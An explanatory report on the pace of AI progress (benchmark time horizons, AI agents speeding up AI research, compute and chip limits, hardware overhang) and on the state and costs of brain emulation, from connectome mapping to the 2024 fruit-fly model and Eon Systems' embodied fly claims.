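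The models did much worse on the tasks in the new set that a computer can't mark automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this gap, since it works best when a program can immediately check whether an answer is right.

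A week-long horizon means much less than the ability to replace an employee for a week. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Naam compares the charts with data from inside the laboratories and finds that, on real work, models reach 80% success only on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. A projection from test scores gives task lengths 33 to 41 times longer.

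Part of that difference arises because METR bases its times on a skilled programmer who is new to the task, and somebody who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three or four times, which fits Naam's explanation that real work is messier than tests. His objection is convincing about the level of ability but weaker about the trend, because even a fortyfold gap is only a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the rate in METR's update. That estimate depends on performance on real work doubling as fast, and Naam argues that at OpenAI it grew far more slowly between June and October.

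### AI systems that do AI research

Laboratories now replace some staff time in AI research with compute by using AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. If agents find better algorithms, effective compute grows faster, which produces better agents. In the extreme version of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system develops its own successor without human help.

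OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, all of them self-reported. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise could come from better delegation.

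A Russian news summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives more of the numbers:

- Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching over a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.
- In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, up from $1,500 in September.
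- The median answer in a survey of 101 research staff was that they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep the agents.
- Staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

At $2,400 a day, agents would cost roughly $600,000 per researcher over a working year, comparable to what many companies pay a senior engineer. As a crude estimate from the survey answer, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7, if a team's output is proportional to its size and 60% of the team with agents is worth the whole team without them. But survey answers about hypothetical trades are poor evidence, and OpenAI's version of the capabilities index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's version.

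The evidence for a larger effect comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's own version of the capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed most of the current speedup to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

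Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported a much bigger benefit, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may well have exaggerated, but both this figure and the lower one could be right. If agents do half of the work 12 times faster and don't speed up the other half, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, a speedup of about 1.8. The unchanged half may include choosing research directions and waiting for experiments.

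Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump with otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with unreleased models. Naam offers two other explanations. One is that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with competitors. The other is faster growth in spending and other inputs, which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also increase its inputs by hiring more people and running more experiments.

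METR has also tested agents on the public model-training contest. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, most of it on ideas that fail. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly tuned record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that agents were cheaper than people only for budgets up to a limit of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The six models are older than the ones behind Anthropic's speedup, and volunteers had already found the easy improvements, so the result is compatible with METR's report on Anthropic, but it suggests that agents were still much better at helping researchers than at replacing them.

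Most likely, the pace of progress at one leading company has doubled, with AI responsible for a good part of the increase. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on whether better agents make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

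### Power, chips, time and data

The 5x growth in compute can't go on forever, and sceptics expect it to end soon. The limit they mention most often is electricity. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes. So far developers have found the power they need. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and it expects current trends to continue through 2030. The largest site it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

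Chip supply looks like a tighter constraint. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5x a year, which is fast but only half the rate of training compute. Laboratories have bridged the difference partly by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. (A laboratory that trains for two years will probably lose to one that starts a year later with better chips and methods.)

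Once training runs stop getting longer, a laboratory that wants to keep increasing its training compute 5x a year will have to double its share of the world's AI chips every year. If it started with 3%, it would need 96% after five years. Growth in training compute will therefore probably slow to around 3x a year or less unless chip production speeds up. If algorithms kept improving at 2.8x a year, effective compute would still grow about 8x a year, down from 14x.

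The supply of good text is also limited, and laboratories have already used much of what is public. Reinforcement learning has eased the shortage because a model can generate its own attempts at a problem and a program can mark them. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR didn't expect a lack of data to hold up progress in the next year. But reinforcement learning eases the shortage most in mathematics and programming. A company can't cheaply generate a million examples of good judgment about which research project to start, and METR found in its November tests that the models were weakest at this kind of judgment.

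### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, thinks the laboratories are scaling the wrong thing. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. A young child has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest models get from text. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, and use those predictions to plan.

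He has also argued mathematically that a language model's longer answers are more likely to be wrong. The model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of going wrong, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of n pieces is right is (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a thousand-piece answer is right only 37% of the time, and a ten-thousand-piece answer is almost never right.

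Evidence from 2026 weighs against this second argument. Agents now often succeed at long tasks in which they write far more than ten thousand pieces of text, because they run their code and fix it when it fails. The formula assumes that errors are permanent, but a model can correct errors in work that it can check.

His argument about the physical world has held up better. METR's software tasks barely involve the physical world, so a time horizon of a week on them is no evidence that a model could learn to run a kitchen. The weak results on judgment also fit his view, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that laboratories haven't yet found a good way to train judgment.

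Even if LeCun is right about language models, he could be wrong about the laboratories. Marcus thinks many recent gains came from adding tools such as code interpreters rather than making models bigger, which means the leading systems are already more than language models. If a better design exists, the large laboratories have the staff and computers to adopt it, and their AI agents might help find it. LeCun's view is therefore a good reason to fund other designs, but a weaker reason to expect the dedicated route to fail.

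### Hardware overhang

Better chips make AGI cheaper for everyone trying to build it. A "hardware overhang" occurs when cheap computing accumulates faster than people learn to use it. If someone then discovers how to build AGI, they could run a huge number of copies right away, and many other groups could already afford to build their own. Capability would jump, and governments and safety researchers would have very little time to respond.

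If computing per dollar improves 1.49x a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $136 million in five years, which a rich company could pay but a small group could not. If algorithmic efficiency also improves 2.8x a year, an equally capable model would cost about $750,000. A small group would probably pay more, because many of the efficiency gains appear only at large scale. But thousands of organisations could afford even $7.5 million, and some of them would be careless.

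*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. More people can reach any given level of capability, and everyone can get more capability for the same money. Big spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else gets them. The delay gives the big spenders and governments some time to prepare. If there were a large overhang and a small group made a sudden discovery, nobody would have that time.

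Some people have used this to argue for building AGI early. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower and more manageable transition, because the compute overhang would be smaller. On this view, it is better to reach AGI while only a few visible companies can afford it.

The argument made more sense when few people were spending much on AI. A large purchase of chips today uses up some of the existing overhang, but it also pays for the next factory and the next generation of chips, so the dedicated effort keeps adding to the stock of computing it was supposed to use up. The data centres that train a model can also run many copies of it afterwards. If the laboratories paused while chips kept improving, a new overhang would build up unless governments also limited chips.

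## Copying a brain into software: steps, costs and present state

The chips that AI companies buy could also run an emulated brain, but nobody knows what to load onto them. To find out, researchers preserve the brain, cut it into slices, image the slices in enough detail to see each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), trace every neuron through the images, and infer how each cell and synapse behaves. They can then run the model and compare it with the living animal. Slicing, imaging and tracing have become far cheaper since the 1980s. Methods for inferring how cells and synapses behave have improved much less, and this limits every existing brain model.

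### Slicing and imaging the tissue

Mapping destroys the brain because researchers fix the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure, then cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick. A block one millimetre deep makes about 33,000 slices at 30 nanometres each. An electron microscope then images every slice. Nearly all existing synapse-level maps came from this method.

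In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay that grew out of the same project as the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, Schons puts each image point at about 10 nanometres in every direction. A mouse brain, at roughly 500 cubic millimetres, contains about 5 × 10^17 such points. At one byte each, the images fill 500 petabytes. A human brain is over two thousand times larger, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that its images would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (one zettabyte is a million petabytes). Recent compression methods have shrunk such data by up to 128 times.

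Electron microscopes show shape very well but reveal little about chemistry. Two synapses can look alike but have different receptors (the proteins that receive the signal), so a modeller working from the images has to guess how they differ in strength and speed.

Expansion microscopy could in principle avoid both the slow imaging and the missing chemistry. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that makes it swell. An ordinary light microscope can't separate things closer together than about 200 nanometres, but in tissue swollen to twenty times its width, that distance corresponds to about 10 nanometres in the original brain. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, which helps them identify types of neuron and synapse.

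Expansion microscopy has a shorter record than electron microscopy. Its best results reach about 20 nanometres sideways, enough to trace tightly packed neurons in samples of mouse cortex. Other groups have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than an electron microscope could, but at a resolution too low for tracing every connection. Somebody still has to combine the speed with the resolution. It won't be easy, because tissue that swells twentyfold in each direction grows 8,000-fold in volume, and a half-millilitre mouse brain becomes about four litres of gel. (X-ray microscopes may eventually avoid much of the slicing too, but they are at an earlier stage.)

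### Tracing neurons and correcting the mistakes

Software follows each neuron from image to image, but it can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one. Both errors corrupt the wiring diagram, so people scroll through the images to find and correct them.

This proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron. At 25 minutes each, proofreading the fly brain's 140,000 neurons would take about 29 person-years. Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about brains and AI, gives a similar figure of 33 person-years for the first version of the FlyWire connectome. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, and each can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading 70 million of them would take 1.4 million person-years.

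Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, reduces the work by a factor of about 80, according to Schons's figures. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, to teach it how real neurons branch and curve. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks, and the system rejects bad joins that a person would once have had to catch. It works on ordinary electron microscope images, including those laboratories already have.

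E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. It delivers genetic instructions into the brain so that each neuron produces a combination of marker proteins that serves as its barcode, and then stains the proteins with coloured antibodies. With 20 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible barcodes. Many of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share a barcode, but close neighbours rarely would. Two fragments with the same barcode on either side of a damaged patch therefore almost certainly belong to the same cell.

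PATHFINDER is further along than barcoding, which researchers have demonstrated only on a small scale. But barcodes give the software evidence that doesn't depend on shape, which should help with neurons too unusual for a network trained on typical ones. The two methods could work together.

### What a connectome costs

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron at 2025 prices, or $5 million for the worm's 302 neurons. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in four decades, or about 12% a year.

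Schons calculates that the price per neuron has to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human for a whole connectome to cost about $1 billion. Getting from $100 to one cent at the old rate would take another 70 years, and even that is optimistic, because proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. But an 80-fold saving from one piece of software equals more than 30 years of progress at the old rate. Whether a mammal's connectome is affordable soon therefore depends mostly on how well automated proofreading works on samples other than those its developers tested it on.

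In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated what a mouse connectome would take. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. (Even those billions would pay for only $2.50 to $7.50 an hour if every neuron took 40 hours, so the Trust must have assumed quicker work on most of them.)

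Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER now make it possible to map a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. If PATHFINDER cut Wellcome's proofreading costs by a factor of 80, proofreading would still cost roughly $90–260 million, and Wellcome's imaging costs would bring the total to about $290–560 million. The $100 million figure is therefore achievable only if expansion microscopy also makes imaging much cheaper and proofreading costs nearly disappear. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions, which looks more realistic, and that further ones would cost tens of millions, since the first project has to buy the microscopes.

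Five years also looks optimistic. Mapping the fly brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and researchers estimate that the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15, according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

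Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment, which is 1,000 times the mouse figure. He guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars in total, assuming that equipment becomes much cheaper in the meantime. He says this guess could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome tells a modeller which neurons connect, but not what they do. In a common simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, incoming signals push the cell's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level:

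τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

Here V is the voltage, V_rest its resting level, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, signals to its neighbours and resets. Running the model requires the threshold and τ for every neuron, and the strength and delay of every synapse.

As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and sometimes whether they excite or inhibit. It doesn't give the current each synapse passes, its delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. Schons estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron needs 100 to 10,000 parameters, so a mouse brain could need up to 700 billion.

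Modellers can estimate the missing numbers by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until its neurons fire in the same way. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, optical methods can record about a million neurons roughly 20 times a second, which produces about 20 million data points a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would produce 14 billion, 700 times as many. For a human, the gap is nearly a millionfold. The gap will probably shrink slowly, because light doesn't penetrate far into brain tissue and electrodes damage it.

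Observing neural activity is also not enough, because many different model settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off and measure how the others respond. Optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons, makes this practical in small animals.

For mammals, researchers hope to infer behaviour from structure. They would collect wiring, chemistry and activity from the same worms, fish and flies, learn how the activity follows from the rest, and apply this to a mouse or human scan. The approach is sensible because tissue can be kept under a microscope for years and a living brain can't, but the inference may not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that brains vary little from fly to fly and that their wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning matters far more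 in the mammalian cortex. The main difficulty is still that, as Paul Allen complained, a scan shows only where the parts are.

### Synapses that cannot learn

Most models also hold their synapses fixed. A living brain changes them all the time, at several speeds:

- Over fractions of a second to seconds, a synapse that has just been busy becomes temporarily stronger or weaker.
- Over minutes to hours, patterns of activity strengthen or weaken it for longer, and much of memory depends on this.
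- Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones.

Some models include the fastest of these changes, but few include the slower ones. Most can therefore react to a stimulus but can't form a lasting memory of it. A human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but then be unable to retain what it had just experienced, which would make it a poor scientist. Today's language models also run with fixed connection strengths, but they can reread hundreds of pages of earlier text. A brain has very little storage of that sort and remembers mainly by changing itself.

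Modellers have equations for longer-lasting changes in synapses, based on laboratory experiments in which researchers stimulated neurons in set patterns. Nobody knows how well these equations describe a brain during normal activity. The real rules are hard to measure because the microscopes that resolve every synapse need dead tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment. Researchers can watch a small number of synapses in a living animal over days, but not the millions in a circuit together with their chemistry.

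Errors in these rules would probably matter. Sleep loss and common sedatives impair memory without rewiring the brain, so a model with the right connectome and slightly wrong rules might learn badly or gradually change in personality.

Researchers could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and then kill and examine them at set times. A 2026 memo on the feasibility of emulation estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. These are one author's rough estimates, and an AI model wrote most of the memo's appendices. The range is wide because nobody knows whether each type of neuron follows its own simple rule or whether the rules depend heavily on the neuron's surroundings.

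### The worm and the zebrafish

The table, which draws mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons, compares the animals that emulation researchers study most.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half | Crawling and other basic behaviour |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as eye control |
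| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, partly proofread | About 1 million | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, almost entirely unproofread | Small samples in hospital patients | Hardware tests with estimated wiring |

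Sceptics often point out that nobody has emulated the worm *C. elegans*, although scientists have had its connectome for 40 years and a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than the worm has. Current models link the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings and reproduce some basic movements, but they don't learn.

Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. While it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings catch less than a third of the neurons in a moving worm and about half in an immobilised one. This explanation is fair, so the failure to emulate the worm is weak evidence that larger brains can't be emulated, though it is strong evidence that a connectome and a fast computer aren't enough.

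Zebrafish larvae suit the work better. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Modellers will be able to compare what each neuron did with how it was connected, instead of combining averages from different fish. The project began in 2019, involved hundreds of failed attempts and has cost more than $10 million. In March 2025 the team released the recordings as a public test, ZAPBench, which compares how well models predict future neural activity. Schons expected the full connectome in 2026.

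### The 2024 fruit-fly model

The fruit fly has provided the best evidence so far that wiring carries a lot of information. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues, working at Berkeley, published a model of the entire adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They gave every neuron the same threshold, leak rate and delay. For each connection they used a very simple rule:

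strength = (number of synapses) × (+1 if exciting, −1 if inhibiting) × g

The researchers set the constant g by trial and error and used the same value throughout the brain. They then activated the digital neurons that detect sugar and let the signals spread. Activity reached the neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis to feed, and the pattern agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. The model also predicted which neurons would take part in grooming the antennae.

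This is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, but its scope is narrow. Most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model had no hormones, hunger or learning. It comes close to the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, though it represents cell types only crudely, because its neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit.

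### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is now head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off dust and eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, he claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from the wiring, the synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and the leaky integrate-and-fire model (Andregg, 2026).

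The company's technical account, published two days later, doesn't mention the 91% figure and is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an integration of parts that other scientists had already published: the 2024 brain model, a model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. The system runs in a loop:

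1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left".
4. Controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies move the legs, which changes what the fly senses next.

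Real flies have over 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's engineers used only a few and set how strongly each affects the body partly by hand. The visual system lights up in the video but hardly influences what the fly does, and Eon calls that activity "somewhat decorative". The company warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

The brain model therefore selects among a few actions but doesn't compute the movements needed to perform them. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, roughly the insect's spinal cord, turn a command to walk into coordinated steps. Eon's system includes none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed assessment on the forum LessWrong, argues that a script with rules such as "if dust, groom" could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same.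 That seems right. The 2024 model's agreement with recordings is still evidence for the brain model, but the walking body adds very little to that evidence.

In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar argument by connecting a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. The group used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial network between the two, and the fly body learned to walk even though the worm has no legs. Realistic movement can evidently come from the trained parts of a system, regardless of which connectome is attached.

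Peer reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. The researchers had suggested that a random network would have done as well as the worm's connectome, but hadn't tested one. One reviewer added that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits may have supplied a real rhythm that the trained network adapted to six legs.

It is unclear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its model's parts, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. Either way, the obvious test would be for Eon to shuffle the fly's wiring, run the demonstration again and see whether the behaviour breaks down. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that without more details nobody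 can tell whether Eon's model is more accurate than a random network. Shiu accepted that the model was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and said he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes his complaint that the company ignored his most important advice, not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed definitions and tests of success. Such tests would have to require more than a convincing video. For instance, researchers could check whether a model correctly predicts what a real fly's neurons do when one of them is silenced.

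Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a better dataset, a newly released map of a male fly with over 166,000 neurons. It also includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now try to have the fly's own circuits move its legs. Within days, people had connected the map to video games, but Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine relied on trained add-ons rather than the connectome. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of visual input. Mineault considers building a working loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

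Schons guesses that researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, given about $100 million for an organised programme of recording and scanning. The Allen Institute gives the same range, but one of its scientists co-wrote the report behind Schons's essay, so the two forecasts are not independent.

### Models of mouse and human brains

No complete mouse connectome exists. The largest densely traced sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of it. The best mouse models cover a column of the visual cortex, with 50,000 neurons by Schons's account and 230,000 by the Allen Institute's. Schons estimates that a simulation of a whole mouse brain with very simple neurons would run on about 20 graphics chips, which would cost roughly $40 an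 hour to rent, so computing power is not the obstacle.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of real time, taking ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. They also cut the number of synapses per neuron to an average of 600, between a fifth and a tenth of the number in a real brain.

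The simulation was a useful test of hardware. The chips spent most of their time waiting for messages from one another, because a neuron on one chip may signal to neurons on thousands of other chips. Faster arithmetic alone would not have helped much. But the simulation does not bring anyone close to copying a person, since nobody knew the wiring or the properties of the neurons.

### What it would cost to run a human emulation

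Suppose that somebody had all the data. The memo that priced the synapse experiments estimates that running one human brain in real time would need about 20,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100. At a rental price of $2 an hour each:

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

Running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year. The memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

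Memory determines the number of chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 20,000 of them hold 1.6 petabytes. That is only about nine bytes for each of the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses, to store where it leads, how strong it is and how it is changing. The 20,000-chip estimate assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. Without deletions, the number rises to about 40,000.

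The speed of an emulation is also limited, because the chips have to update the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and exchange signals before the next update. At ten times real time, they would have 10 microseconds for each step, but the memo estimates that the calculations alone would take 11. Its estimate of the top speed is therefore around five times real time. At that speed, an hour of the emulated person's thought would cost about $8,000.

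These estimates are rough. The chip count depends on calculations in the appendices that the AI model mostly wrote. Schons also gives 20,000 chips, but the memo relies heavily on the report he worked on, so the agreement is weak evidence. The memo also describes a four-year scan of a whole mouse brain as if it had been done, but nobody has completed such a scan.

A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, so on these figures an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as the person it copied. If computing per dollar kept improving 1.49x a year, as it has for AI chips since 2023, the price would fall to $200 an hour in about 9 to 13 years. This assumes that memory gets cheaper at the same rate, and an emulation depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

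## What brain research gives to AI research

AI developers could benefit from brain emulation research long before anyone copies a human brain. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while the largest language models train on more than ten trillion. If neuroscientists discovered how children learn from so little, developers could build that method into an ordinary AI system without copying the rest of the brain.

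### Technology coupling and Eth's diagrams

Two technologies may be coupled because one is a necessary step towards the other, or because one makes the other so easy that somebody is bound to build it. Technologies that share an input can be linked in much the same way, because a grant for one pays for part of the other.

A funder who wants emulation to come first has to ask how much a grant speeds up each technology. Suppose emulation would arrive in year E and brain-derived AI in year B, and the grant brings them forward by e and b years. Emulation comes first only if

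E − e < B − b

If brain-derived AI is due ten years before emulation, a grant that brings emulation forward by fifteen years and brain-derived AI forward by six will still fail to make emulation arrive first.

Eth drew a diagram of the fields that feed each route and then merged the diagrams. The table gives the direct inputs.

| Route | Direct inputs | What it needs to know about brains |
|---|---|---|
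| De novo AI | Computing hardware, AI research | Nothing |
| Brain-derived AI | Computing hardware, neuroscience | General principles of how brains process information |
| Whole brain emulation | Computing hardware (probably more of it), neuroscience, nanoscale neural probes | Details of what the parts do |

Other fields contribute less directly. Nanotechnology supplies new materials for chips and would supply the probes. Faster chips let AI researchers test more algorithms, better algorithms help engineers design chips, and both help neuroscientists. The diagrams leave out training data, which was understandable in 2017 but is a large omission because today's models depend on text that people wrote for other purposes.

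Nanoscale neural probes, which do not exist yet, would record from inside a living brain at a resolution finer than a single cell, with many working at once. Eth argues that such probes would favour emulation over brain-derived AI, which both Eth and Bostrom consider the least safe of the three. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, and neurons influence one another through about ten common chemicals and some 200 less common ones. No existing instrument can follow such activity across a whole circuit in a living brain. An emulation needs all this detail, but the designers of a brain-derived AI could get by with a few principles and invent their own algorithms for whatever they didn't understand.

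Eth concedes that the probes would also help brain-derived AI relative to de novo AI. But he expects emulation and brain-derived AI to arrive fairly close together, with de novo AI much earlier or much later. A three-year shift could reverse a two-year gap between emulation and brain-derived AI, but not a twenty-year gap between brain-derived and de novo AI.

This argument probably underestimates how useful the probes would be to people who don't want an emulation. They would show synapses changing in a living brain, which is the information that current brain models most obviously lack. A company looking for the brain's learning method would want the same information. The two-year gap also looks optimistic, because a useful principle might come from a small piece of mouse cortex, whereas a human emulation needs a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that emulation could do without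 such probes by combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on living neurons, and most emulation researchers have since taken that approach.

### Convolutional networks, dopamine and replay

AI has taken less from neuroscience than its vocabulary suggests. The best example of what it has taken is the convolutional network, a design for recognising images. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others to the same edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a program, the neocognitron, with alternating layers that imitated the two kinds of cell. LeCun and his colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and AlexNet was a much larger descendant.

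Even so, convolutional networks depart from biology in an important way by sliding the same small filter across the whole image. On a 28 × 28 image, a 5 × 5 filter has 25 adjustable weights, while a layer connecting every input point separately to every output point would have 784 × 784, or about 615,000. Cortex has no known way of copying connection strengths from one place to another, so each patch has to develop its own edge detectors.

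Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology and mathematics. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out temporal-difference learning, in which a program predicts how much reward will follow from its situation and corrects the prediction at each step:

error = reward now + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present one)

Here γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the error is positive, things have gone better than expected and the program raises its estimate.

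In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning when to expect fruit juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice came. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted it, and if the juice didn't come, they went quiet at the moment it was due. In 1997, nearly a decade after Sutton published the algorithm, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matches the error in the equation. So AI research had helped to explain dopamine.

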